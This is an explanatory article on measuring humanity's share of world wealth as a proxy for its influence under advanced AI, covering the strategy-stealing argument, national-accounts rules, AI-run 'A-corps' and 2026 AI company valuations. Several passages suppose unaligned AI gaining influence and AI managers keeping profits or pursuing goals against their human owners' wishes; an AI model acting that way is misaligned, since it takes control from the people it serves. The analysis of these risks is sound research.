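# Humanity's share of world wealth as a measure of its influence under advanced AI

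## Why share of wealth is used to measure humanity's influence

Humanity's share of world wealth is the market value of everything that humans own, net of debts, divided by the market value of everything that anyone owns, AI systems included. By legal ownership, the figure is 100% today, because the law does not recognise AI systems as owners. It would become informative if AI systems came to earn, own and manage a good part of the economy. Some people argue that humans would do well enough in that future if they kept most of the influence over it, meaning the ability to shape what happens, now and in the long run, toward what they want. People use wealth as a proxy for influence because they have no direct way to measure influence, whereas wealth can be measured using market prices.

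The best-known argument of this kind comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Suppose that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that humans do not share, controls the other 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving things humans like, in expectation. This hope depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it. If the unaligned AI makes money in some clever way, an AI working for humans can do the same, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

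Christiano adds that the influence must be *flexible*, meaning that humans can decide later what to do with it. An AI that wants only paperclips can commit itself immediately, but humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need influence they can hold now and direct later. Money in the bank is a simple everyday example, which is one reason the argument moves so easily from influence to wealth.

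### The symmetry argument

The mathematics behind the 99% comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In the game it analyzes, each of n players picks an action. The actions and an unknown fact about the environment determine each player's share. No share is negative, and the shares sum to 1. The game is symmetric, so if players swap actions, they also swap shares. When the game is applied to AI, each player represents an equal slice of today's resources, and the shares are shares of the future.

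Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, provided the coalition knows how the other side plays. With k = 100, for example, the AI is one player in a hundred. The humans split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI, and each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the AI uses. The AI and the 99 groups are then interchangeable, so each expects 1/100 of the shares, and the humans together expect 99/100. The 99 groups need no common plan or shared secrets, which is important because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

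However, the proof makes the strong assumptions that the humans know the AI's strategy and can use it from their own position. In the real world, the right way to gather resources depends on an agent's location and circumstances, and Taylor saw no obvious way to translate one agent's behaviour into a strategy that someone in a different position could follow. The guaranteed share also rises in steps as a coalition grows. A commenter on the post pointed out that in some symmetric games, a coalition with almost two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the value.

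A group with a share below one half has no useful guarantee. Taylor constructed a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular of k actions split everything among themselves. A majority can agree on one action at random, and an outsider then has a 1/k chance of matching it. When k is large, a group with 49% of the players ends up with almost nothing, even though the rules favour nobody. So a fall in humanity's share from 55% to 45% differs in kind from a fall from 99% to 90%, though both are about ten points, because it takes humanity below one half.

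Christiano does not think the assumption is really true, but he thinks it is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it could fail. He lists eleven ways it could. The most important, in his view, is that humans may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI, which would leave them without the means to copy an unaligned AI's strategy. Others are more troubling for wealth share as a measure, because influence shifts while ownership stays the same. Holders of 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it, a threat the majority cannot copy. Or an AI with 1% of resources might devote all of them to the long-run future while humans devote a tenth of their 99%. The AI would then be using 1 unit against humans' 9.9, giving it roughly 9% of the influence (Christiano says 10%). The assumption can also underestimate a large majority, which may be able to stop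 a minority without copying it.

### Why wealth is the stand-in

Saying that humans hold 99% of resources requires a common unit, because resources include things as different as land, computers, patents and ports. In *Money and Power*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1971) described a barter economy with 500,000 goods, where every good has 499,999 prices, one in terms of each of the others. Money reduces these to a single price, so different holdings can be added together. Political power has no such unit. Soldiers, tanks and votes are as easy to count as pigs or gold, but people have never agreed on exchange rates between them, such as how many votes a tank is worth.

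Wealth can also be converted into other resources. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, observed that the owner of an oil field can easily convert it into a factory, whereas a state that can deter a nuclear attack will struggle to convert that ability into leadership of the Third World. He granted that some political resources are more exchangeable than others but thought that none is nearly as exchangeable as money. Flexible influence requires this convertibility, because someone who does not yet know what they will want is best served by whatever converts most easily into other things.

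Advanced AI gives a further reason to look at ownership. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho write that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do, might generate immense output and still leave many people with no way to earn a living. Even if well-paid jobs survive, the share of income that goes to capital may rise greatly. Humans who can no longer sell their labour have to live on what they own or what someone gives them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also rejects the view that money will stop mattering, and includes factories and data centres in "capital" along with money.

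Wealth is still not the same thing as influence. In *Of the Real and Nominal Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith responded to Hobbes's claim that wealth is power. He argued that a great fortune directly conveys only the power to buy other people's labour or its produce. The owner may be able to use it to acquire civil or military power, but possession alone does not confer either. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* also lists humanity's share of wealth, social power, prestige and decision-making authority as separate things that humans could lose.

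### Calculating the share

For each kind of asset, let p be its price, h the quantity that humans hold and a the quantity that AI systems hold. Then, summing over all assets,

share = Σ p·h / Σ p·(h + a)

Debts enter with a minus sign. If humans owe AI systems money, the loan is a negative holding for the humans and an equal positive holding for the AI systems, so it lowers the top line and cancels out of the bottom one. (Who counts as the holder when a company stands between a person and an asset is a matter for accounting rules.)

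Suppose the only assets are plots of land and data centres, each costing 1. Humans own 80 plots and 10 data centres. AI systems own 10 data centres and no land. Human wealth is 80 + 10 = 90, total wealth is 80 + 20 = 100, and humanity's share is 90%.

If the price of a data centre rises to 10 while land stays at 1, human wealth becomes 80 + 100 = 180 and total wealth becomes 80 + 200 = 280. The human share falls to about 64%, although nobody has bought, sold or built anything. Human wealth has doubled through a holding gain, which is a rise in wealth that comes only from a change in price. Whether humans have lost influence depends on what they want. Their land still grows the same crops if they want food, but if they want computing power, their 80 plots now exchange for 8 data centres instead of 80.

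### Three questions to ask of a wealth share

Market value is the latest trading price multiplied by the total quantity in existence. If one of twenty data centres sold yesterday for 10, the calculation values all twenty at 10 each, even though nobody has tried to sell the other nineteen and there may be no buyers for them at that price. A valuation remains paper wealth until the owner turns it into money, goods or decisions. A mistaken price distorts the share of wealth just as much as a mistaken count of the assets would.

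An asset's price can also be sound and still leave its holder worse placed, if the things that influence requires become more expensive relative to it. The relative price is the price of one thing measured in units of another, as with the land and the data centres. Smith held that money measures exchangeable value exactly, but only "at the same time and place". He gave the example of a statute of Elizabeth I that made colleges reserve a third of the rent on their leases in corn, meaning grain. By Smith's day that third commonly brought in nearly double what came from the other two thirds, which were fixed sums of money. The money rents had therefore sunk to about a quarter of their old value in corn, although the colleges were still paid in full.

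Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, expects something similar on a larger scale. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Afterwards it meant factories and infrastructure, which earned higher returns and could grow much faster. AI may also bring new forms of capital, including computing power and AI systems, and owning most of today's capital does not guarantee owning most of the new kinds. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, thinks there is a good chance that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI will have very long-lasting consequences. If so, the timing of this change may matter a great deal.

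A person can hold title to an asset without controlling it. Title is legally recognised ownership, while control rights are the right to decide how the asset is used, for example by voting shares or appointing directors. An exchange in the comments on the strategy-stealing post illustrates the gap. Wei Dai objected that an AI which defers to its user's short-term preferences will also defer to the user's mistakes, and that humans may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that, rather than telling the AI to start a car company because car companies are profitable, he meant something more like asking it to make him money and then to "make sure that I remain in control of that company and its profits".

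That request asks for staying in charge as well as getting rich, so Christiano evidently regarded the two as separate aims. He then named a request he thought better than either, which is for the AI to acquire flexible influence that he can use to get what he wants. Wei Dai suspected him of meaning narrow preferences when arguing for safety and broad ones when arguing for competitiveness. In his defense, Christiano conceded that the user may be unable to tell whether they are in control of the situation. For example, an owner could hold a firm's shares and collect the dividends but have no way to check who is running it.

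Ownership also depends on someone enforcing it. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, argues that once AIs outcompete humans economically, humanity's entire stake in the future depends on the survival of the present system of laws, contracts and property rights, and that AIs should therefore have their own reasons to uphold it. A commenter on the essay disputes this remedy, arguing that a state will keep redistributing AI-generated wealth only if humans keep a very large influence over it, and that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent. If the commenter is right, the reasoning behind the measure is circular, because wealth share is supposed to indicate how much influence humans have, yet humans keep their wealth only while they have enough influence to defend it.

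### Testing the measure against outcomes

Baldwin described a "paradox of unrealized power" in international politics, in which states with enormous resources fail to get their way against much weaker ones. A common explanation is that the strong states use their resources badly, but Baldwin thought that more often their resources suited a different task. He concluded that nobody can call a thing a power resource without specifying who is trying to get whom to do what. *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (Hart 1976) compares measuring power by control over resources, over actors, and over events and outcomes, and judges the last of these best. Wealth share measures resources, so it should be checked against outcomes.

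For any wealthy holder, whether a person, a company or a state, that check requires knowing what the holder wanted, how much wealth they could use to get it, and whether it happened. What the holder wanted has to be established first. A shareholder who wanted dividends and received them has succeeded, even without casting a vote. If the same shareholder, with the same shares, wanted to replace the board and could not, their wealth did not get them what they wanted.

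## How national accounts count wealth and assign it to owners

Most governments measure wealth by the rules of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the United Nations manual that also defines gross domestic product. The UN Economic and Social Council backed the 2025 edition in a resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), which passed without a vote. The new edition adds guidance on subjects such as digitalization but keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition, which does not include AI systems as owners. Any calculation of humanity's share of wealth would probably still have to start from this framework, since the existing statistics follow it.

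### The national balance sheet

A balance sheet lists the value of what someone owns and owes on a given date, and net worth is the difference. The United Nations' *Chapter 14*, a draft chapter for the new edition of its national accounts manual, describes balance sheets for single companies or households, for whole sectors and for countries. When one resident of a country owes money to another, the debt and the matching asset cancel in the country's total. The country's net worth is therefore the value of its buildings, machines, land and other non-financial assets, plus its net claims on foreigners. For the world as a whole, claims between countries cancel too.

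National accounts treat a company's shares as something it owes its shareholders. Suppose a company has a factory worth 100 and owes a bank 30, and its shares trade at 70 in total. Its own net worth is 100 − 30 − 70 = 0, and the 70 appears on the shareholders' balance sheets. In this way, the accounts assign the company's wealth to its owners. If the shares traded at 90 instead, the company's own net worth would be −20, even if the factory was busy and the company was repaying its loan on time.

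In principle, national accounts value every asset at the price someone would pay to acquire it on the balance sheet date. Listed shares are recorded at their market value, but compilers have to estimate the value of unlisted companies. For an unlisted company with a book value (assets minus debts) of 10, compilers may use 10. If listed companies in the same industry trade at 2.4 times book value, compilers may use 24. If an investor recently bought 1% of the company for 0.6, compilers may use 60. The United Nations includes all three methods among its preferred ones and provides a decision tree for choosing between them.

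Other assets are valued differently. National accounts record loans at the amount the borrower owes, with a supplementary entry if repayment looks doubtful. They normally value software, which in the new edition explicitly includes artificial intelligence, at what it cost to make, less depreciation and adjusted to current prices. A model that cost 1 billion to develop therefore appears as an asset of roughly 1 billion, even if investors pay far more for the company because it owns the model.

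### Holding gains

A simple identity links the balance sheets at the start and end of a year:

closing value = opening value + net purchases + other changes in quantity + holding gains

Net purchases include new investment, less depreciation. Other changes in quantity come from events such as discovering an oil field or losing a bridge in a war. Holding gains go into a separate revaluation account, which records only the effect of changing prices.

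In the earlier example of land and data centres, the revaluation account would show a gain of 90 each for humans and AI systems. Humanity's share still fell, because that gain doubled human wealth but multiplied AI wealth by ten.

The United Nations also divides each holding gain into a neutral part, which reflects changes in the general price level, and a real part, which reflects changes in relative prices. If prices in general rise by 5% and an asset goes from 100 to 120, the neutral gain is 5 and the real gain is 15. Someone who kept 100 in cash has a real loss of 5. Neutral gains raise everyone's net worth in the same proportion, so prices change wealth shares only through real gains and losses.

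### Legal owners and economic owners

Every asset in the accounts has a legal owner and an economic owner. The legal owner is entitled by law to the benefits of the asset. The economic owner is entitled to the benefits of using the asset because it accepts the risks. They are usually the same, but when they differ, the asset goes on the economic owner's balance sheet. For example, an airline may lease a plane from a bank on terms that amount to buying it on credit. The bank holds title, but the airline bears the risk that the plane flies half empty, so the airline's balance sheet shows the plane and a debt, and the bank's shows a loan.

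The new edition goes further for oil and minerals, which governments often own and companies extract. Under the old rules, the whole deposit stayed on the government's balance sheet. Under the new ones, compilers split it according to how much of the future resource rent (roughly, revenue minus the cost of extraction) each party will receive. According to the draft, the extractor decides how fast the deposit runs down, but this doesn't affect the split. An extractor that made every decision and kept a tenth of the rent would be assigned a tenth of the asset.

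Economic ownership depends on who receives the benefits and bears the risks, not on who has control. If an AI manager makes every decision at a company but bears none of the risk, a person who holds shares in the company, collects the dividends and bears the losses is still both the legal and the economic owner of those shares, and the AI owns nothing in either sense.

AI systems also have no balance sheet. To have one, an entity must be able to own assets in its own right and make economic decisions for which it is legally responsible. The United Nations recognises two main types of such units: households and legal or social entities. An AI system is not a household, and unless the law makes it a legal entity, any assets it manages are recorded as someone else's.

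National accounts can attribute an AI system's decisions to its owners. When a foreign-owned subsidiary keeps its profits, compilers following United Nations guidance record them as if the owners had received and reinvested them, because keeping the profits can be seen as the owners' deliberate investment decision. This is reasonable for an ordinary subsidiary, but if an AI system ran the subsidiary and kept the profits against the owners' wishes, compilers would still record the owners as having reinvested them.

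### How much wealth there is

The research arm of the consultancy McKinsey put total world wealth at $600 trillion in 2025, with households holding 95% of it. It separately put the world's real assets, such as property, machinery and intellectual property, at $620 trillion. The two totals should be equal for the world as a whole, so the $20 trillion gap gives some idea of how rough such estimates are. Household wealth had grown by $40 trillion in a year. Only a fifth of that came from net new investment, and McKinsey describes the increase as mainly paper gains.

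UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) estimates that personal wealth grew by 10.8% in 2025 across 56 markets that hold an estimated 92% or more of the world's wealth. McKinsey's figure is 7.3%. UBS warns that its own figure looks too strong because the dollar fell. The euro rose almost 9% against the dollar, which made European wealth look larger in dollars. Exchange rates affect shares as well as totals. Asia-Pacific's wealth grew by 5.9% in the same year, but its share of world wealth fell from almost 36% to 32.8%, partly because many of its currencies follow the dollar. If AI systems held mainly American assets and humans held assets everywhere, a weaker dollar could raise humanity's share without any change in what humans or AI systems could do.

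These totals leave out people's skills, which the SNA does not count as assets. For many people, the ability to earn a living is worth more than everything they own. If AI systems made that ability worthless, the loss would not appear on any balance sheet. The AI models that replaced workers would count as software, so measured wealth might well rise. As long as people owned the models, humanity's share by title would stay at 100%.

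The accounts also leave out anything without a legal owner who can claim its benefits, and they generally leave out governments' promises of social security pensions. The United Nations recognises that people have good reason to expect those pensions, but does not generally treat the promises as liabilities. A retired person with a good state pension and no savings therefore counts as having no wealth. Future humans who live on transfers could likewise have very little wealth but be comfortable and secure for as long as the transfers last.

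Much of the world is also missing from the raw data. The World Inequality Database (WID), a research project that publishes wealth figures for 216 countries, has direct observations for about 20% of its combinations of country and year since 1980. These cover around two thirds of world income, because large and rich countries keep better records. The project predicts the rest from national income, life expectancy, urban population and similar variables, and where those are missing too, it uses trends or averages for the region (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2026, *Estimation of Global Wealth Aggregates in WID.world*).

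### Market value and book value

In *Capital is Back* (2014), Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman measured national wealth in two ways, and Bauluz and colleagues still use both. Market-value national wealth is the wealth of the private sector plus that of the government, with companies counted at what their shares trade for. Book-value national wealth counts companies at their assets minus their debts instead:

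book-value wealth = market-value wealth + (book value of companies − market value of their shares)

Tobin's Q is the ratio of a company's market value to its book value. If a company has a book value of 100 and its shares are worth 50 in total, Q is 0.5. The other 50 counts toward book-value national wealth but not toward any shareholder's wealth at market prices.

Piketty and Zucman found that German companies had low market values relative to their assets, and suggested shared control as one reason. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders therefore cannot use the company's assets exactly as they please. Investors will pay less for the shares if they expect workers to use their seats to protect jobs or wages at the expense of profits. The factories are just as productive, and the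 workers have influence over them that no measure of their personal wealth includes.

This explanation is plausible, but a low Q does not prove that shareholders lack control, because company accounts may overstate what the assets are worth. A high Q is just as ambiguous, because it can come from research that the accounts undervalue or from market power, which lets a company charge more. McKinsey estimates that American shares traded at 2.4 times corporate net assets in 2025, compared with around 1 in most other countries. This does not mean that American shareholders have more than twice as much control over their companies.

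The German case does suggest one way that a loss of control over AI-run companies might appear in the statistics. If shareholders could no longer direct these companies, and investors expected lower payouts as a result, share prices would fall and human wealth would fall with them. Total wealth would fall by the same amount, since humans would own all of it. Humanity's share by title would therefore remain 100%, and the loss of control would show up only as a fall in the level of wealth.

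### Inferring who owns what

National totals do not show which people own the wealth, so distributional accounts try to divide the totals between groups. For its series, the US Federal Reserve relies mainly on a three-yearly survey of what households own, and scales the answers to match national totals. Researchers associated with the WID have used another method, in which they infer how much people own from the interest and dividends shown in their tax records.

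The method's estimate depends on the assumed rate of return. Suppose an economy has 1,000 of bonds and bank deposits, which pay 30 in interest, and the rich receive 12 of the 30. If everyone earns the average return of 3%, the rich own 12/0.03 = 400, or 40% of the total. But if the rich earn 6%, perhaps because they hold corporate bonds while others keep money in low-interest accounts, the same tax records imply that they own only 12/0.06 = 200, or 20%.

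A dispute about American wealth was mainly about whether the rich earn higher returns than others on the same class of asset. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016) assumed equal returns within each class, and estimated that the richest 0.1% of Americans had increased their share of wealth from 7% in 1978 to 22% in 2012. Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2019) allowed for the higher returns that the rich earn. They put the share of the top 0.1% at about 15%, compared with more than 20% under equal returns, and their correction halved the estimated rise since 1980.

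The division of wealth among humans matters here only because the same problem would arise in dividing wealth between humans and AI systems. Many AI-run companies might have no listed shares. One way to value an unlisted company under the SNA is to multiply its earnings by its industry's price-to-earnings ratio, which again assumes a rate of return. If AI-run companies earned unusually high returns on their assets, or if investors expected their profits to grow unusually fast, the industry's ratio could badly misstate their value.

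### An AI-run company with human shareholders

Suppose humans own and directly run assets worth 60. AI systems run the only company, which has assets worth 40 and no debts. Humans own all of its shares, which trade at a total of 60.

Counting by title means assigning wealth to its legal owners, and a company's wealth to its shareholders. Humans then own 60 + 60 = 120 at market value, or 60 + 40 = 100 at book value. Both figures equal total wealth, so the human share is 100% in either case.

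Counting by control means assigning wealth to whoever decides how it is used. Humans then have only the 60 they run themselves, which is 60/120 = 50% of the total at market value and 60/100 = 60% at book value.

The table shows what happens when the share price changes and nothing else does. The last row uses McKinsey's ratio for American companies.

| Value of the company's shares | Tobin's Q | Human share by title | By control, at market value | By control, at book value |
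|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| 40 | 1.0 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 60 | 1.5 | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 96 | 2.4 | 100% | 38% | 60% |

If a crash took the shares from 96 to 20, the human owners would lose 76, yet the human share by control would rise from 38% to 75%, even though the AI managers would still control all the same decisions. Book value avoids this problem, but it is not always better. If the shares trade above book value because the company's AI model is worth much more than it cost to build, the AI managers are directing something valuable that the books leave out. The 50% figure is then closer to the truth, whereas the 60% figure is closer if investors are just too optimistic.

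The example also assumes that control is all or nothing, but several parties can share control of one company, as the German boards show. If the shareholders can dismiss the AI managers, and understand the business well enough to know when they should, some of the company's 40 arguably belongs on the human side. National accounts have no rule for dividing an asset this way, so anyone who counts by control has to make one up.

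### Wealth with no human owner

As long as AI systems cannot own property, the human share by title stays at 100%, however much of the economy they run. Suppose the AI-run company reinvests its profits until its assets have grown from 40 to 4,000, while humans still run assets worth 60. At book value, the human share by control falls to about 1.5%, but the share by title is still 100% because everything the company acquires belongs, through the company, to its shareholders.

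The share by title can fall only if wealth passes to an owner that is not human and has no human owners, even indirectly. A foundation is one such owner, because it has no shareholders. Another is a purpose trust, which holds assets for a stated aim instead of for particular people. In 2022, the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave its voting shares to a purpose trust and the rest to a non-profit organisation. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation also hold rights in AI companies for a stated purpose. If the shareholders in the example gave a quarter of their shares, worth 15, to a foundation, humans would own 105 out of 120, or 87.5%.

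A fair amount of wealth is already in this position. Bauluz and colleagues find that non-profit organisations own about 5% of private wealth, on average, in countries with separate data on households and non-profits. It would be strange to call this wealth lost to humanity when people run these organisations, generally for the benefit of other people, but less strange if AI systems ran them. Even then the statistics might not show much, because the WID's figure for private wealth combines households with non-profits. Where the WID has no separate data on households, it assumes that non-profits own the usual 5%, so a large transfer of wealth to foundations in one of those countries would not appear at all.

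Ordinary companies might lose their human owners too. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company laws, a person could set up a company, bind it by contract to follow the decisions of software, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. It is uncertain whether courts would accept such a company.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems would run but humans would always own. Their main concern is legal responsibility rather than wealth. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so after an accident it may be impossible to tell which agent caused it or who should pay. An A-corp would hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. A public record would identify its human owners, who would normally risk only what they had invested. They could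 also limit how much an agent spent, because the agent would have access to the A-corp's assets but not to their personal bank accounts.

However, the AI manager has nearly all the power within the A-corp. The human owner first gives the manager a cryptographic key, and whoever holds the key can spend the company's money, agree to contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can give other AI agents narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. Arbel and colleagues call the full set of powers "owner" permissions, although the AI holding them legally owns nothing.

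The article predicts that competition will shape what A-corps do. AI agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so a manager has good reason to share its key only with agents that share its goals. A-corps that are careless about this will waste their resources and fail. The survivors should behave like single agents with consistent goals, which the article predicts will generally be those of the senior AI managers. If so, every national balance sheet would count an A-corp's wealth as belonging to humans, while that wealth served goals its human owners might not share.

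An economy of A-corps would thus resemble the example above, with humans holding 100% of wealth by title and 50% or 60% by control. If a government later dropped the requirement for human owners and let the company own itself, humanity's share by title would immediately fall from 100% to 50% at market value. The same AI manager would still hold the same key, so humans would have as much say in running the company as before, but they would lose their right to its profits and sale proceeds, and any legal power they still had to replace the manager.

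## AI company valuations in 2025 and 2026

When wealth is counted by control, humanity's share depends heavily on the price of AI companies, and that price can change a great deal in a day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

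Dividing $2 trillion by the opening price of $111.50 gives about 18 billion shares, so Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares in the IPO. At the closing price of $97, all 18 billion were worth about $1.75 trillion. The $14.50 fall in price reduced Anthropic's market value by about $260 billion, more than three times what the company had just raised, although its computers, models and staff were the same at the end of the day as at the start.

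In the following week, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, and on 30 November they closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The most recent price, about $126 at the close on 4 December, is calculated from two reports. Early that day the shares stood at $114.44, down 5.45%, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, so they must have closed at about $121 the day before. They then recovered to finish more than 4% up, at a record, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026).

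| Date (2026) | Price per share | Implied value of all 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO price | $83 | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion |
| 4 December, close | about $126 | $2.27 trillion |

The implied value rose by about $940 billion from its low to the latest close, in less than two weeks. That is only about 0.16% of McKinsey's $600 trillion estimate of world wealth in 2025. Swings of this size would matter much more if AI companies made up a third or a half of all wealth.

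Most of the $2.27 trillion is paper wealth. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately at $83, to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the two sales together covered only about 7% of the company. Nobody knows what the other 93% would fetch if its owners all tried to sell. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If so, part of the price may reflect a shortage of shares.

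In October, the research firm New Constructs had said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, or about $8 a share. The latest price is nearly 16 times that. Estimates can differ this much because most of the value of a fast-growing company lies in profits it has not yet made. In the simplest valuation formula, a company that will pay its owners D next year, with payments growing at a rate g for ever, is worth

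value = D / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return investors require. If D is 1, r is 8% and g is 6%, the company is worth 50. If investors come to expect growth of 7%, it is worth 100, and if they expect 5%, it is worth 33. No company grows at a constant rate for ever, but the formula does show how a small change in expectations can double a price. At the close on its first day, Anthropic was worth about 54 times its yearly revenue, taking twice its revenue for the first half of 2026 as a year's worth.

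### A loss for Anthropic and a gain for Amazon

Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Yet the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through what Stan describes as a one-off charge. Most of the loss came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes and derivatives, so the company had not spent $104 billion more than it earned. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms, and a derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a company's shares.

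Suppose an investor lends a company 10 and may exchange the loan for 10 shares, each worth 1. If the share price then rises to 5, the loan is worth 50. If the company reports the loan at its current value, it records a debt of 50 instead of 10 and a loss of 40. The investor can record a gain of 40. No money has changed hands, and the loss arose only because the company's prospects improved. It is still a real cost to the other shareholders, since the company will give up shares worth 50 in return for the 10 it borrowed.

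National accounts treat ordinary shares in much the same way, as something the company owes.

Amazon held some of these notes. It had put about $8 billion into Anthropic since 2023, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). An April 2026 Amazon filing valued the stake at $74.2 billion, with $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on the stake in the first quarter of 2026. Of this, $12.3 billion came from marking up the stake after Anthropic raised money from investors at a $380 billion valuation and Amazon converted some of its notes into stock. When the notes Amazon holds rise in value, Anthropic records a loss and Amazon records a gain, although the two companies' totals cover different periods and need not match.

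By June 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $61.5 billion in March 2025, and outside estimates of the value of Amazon's stake had reached $135 billion to $160 billion. The increase did not give Amazon any votes. Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud computing over ten years. This is a more tangible benefit to Amazon, but it comes from a contract, and Amazon would receive it even if Anthropic's share price were lower, as long as Anthropic could pay.

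Amazon's share price presumably reflects the value of its Anthropic stake, so adding the two companies' market values counts that stake twice. National accounts correct for this double counting, and anyone estimating the AI sector's size from a list of the most valuable companies would have to do the same.

### Evidence for a bubble

An asset is in a bubble when its price is far above what its future income can justify. Nobody can observe future income, so tests for bubbles have to use indirect signs.

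Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge used a large language model to search about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* for signs of speculation, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The model identified about 468,000 articles that discussed financial markets in substance and scored them for those signs. The economists then put the scores into three statistical models, which weighted them differently.

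One of the study's three methods gave a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026, compared with 94% for the period before the dot-com crash of 2000. The school's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), leads with the 97%, but the other two methods put the probability at only about 40% (The Intellectualist, 2026, *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*). All three figures are probabilities that a bubble exists, not that a crash is imminent.

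Journalists warn of crashes much too often. Their coverage implied an average 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but the true frequency was 5.7%, according to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026). The economists studying this coverage therefore checked whether the warnings were stronger than usual for the press, and found that in 2026 they were. This correction seems sensible, and the resulting index reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's 12-month return by 11%. But the economists had only 22 known bubbles for comparison, and the same articles yielded bubble probabilities of both 40% and 97%, depending on the model used.

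Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices will keep rising, inflows of new money, and companies issuing new shares. In January 2026 he thought the fourth was missing. By November he put the chance of a bubble in the US stock market at 70% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). Over the previous 12 months, American companies had issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back. A year earlier, they had bought back $69 billion more than they issued.

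The rocket maker SpaceX, which listed in June, accounts for $2.2 trillion of that $2.4 trillion. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, even if it sells only a small part of its shares, so the test for whether prices are too high itself depends on multiplying the latest price by the total number of shares. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, still a reversal from the year before. Lamont described the market as "not absurdly overvalued" and was unsure whether companies were selling shares because the price was good or because they needed money for data centres.

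*Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) describes a simpler test. Grantham's investment firm, GMO, calls any price a bubble if, after inflation, it is more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend. By that definition, the American stock market has been in a bubble for a long time. But some of the 300 or more cases GMO studied turned out to be lasting changes, such as the rise in oil prices after 1970. The test cannot distinguish a mania from a permanent improvement while it is happening, and investors disagree about whether AI is a permanent improvement.

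Another comparison, *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (2025), looked for early warnings in research activity and market data from the dot-com years. The patterns of the AI years were too different for it to confidently identify a bubble, which means that either there is no bubble or it has taken a new form.

In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp correction had grown. The committee's job is to protect the financial system from a fall in prices, and it can do that without knowing when the fall will come. Prices can stay high for years before they fall, as Japanese land and share prices did in the late 1980s. Investors who sold in response to the warning would have missed a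 roughly sixfold rise in Anthropic's valuation since February 2026 alone.

### The case from revenue and earnings

The main argument against a bubble is that profits have grown too. O'Mahony (2026), in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble*, reports that earnings in the American technology sector have risen so fast that valuations, measured as price relative to earnings, have fallen even as share prices have climbed. For example, if a share rises from 100 to 150 while yearly earnings per share rise from 4 to 7.5, the ratio falls from 25 to 20. Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster, and in the first half of 2026 it was more than three times the total for 2025.

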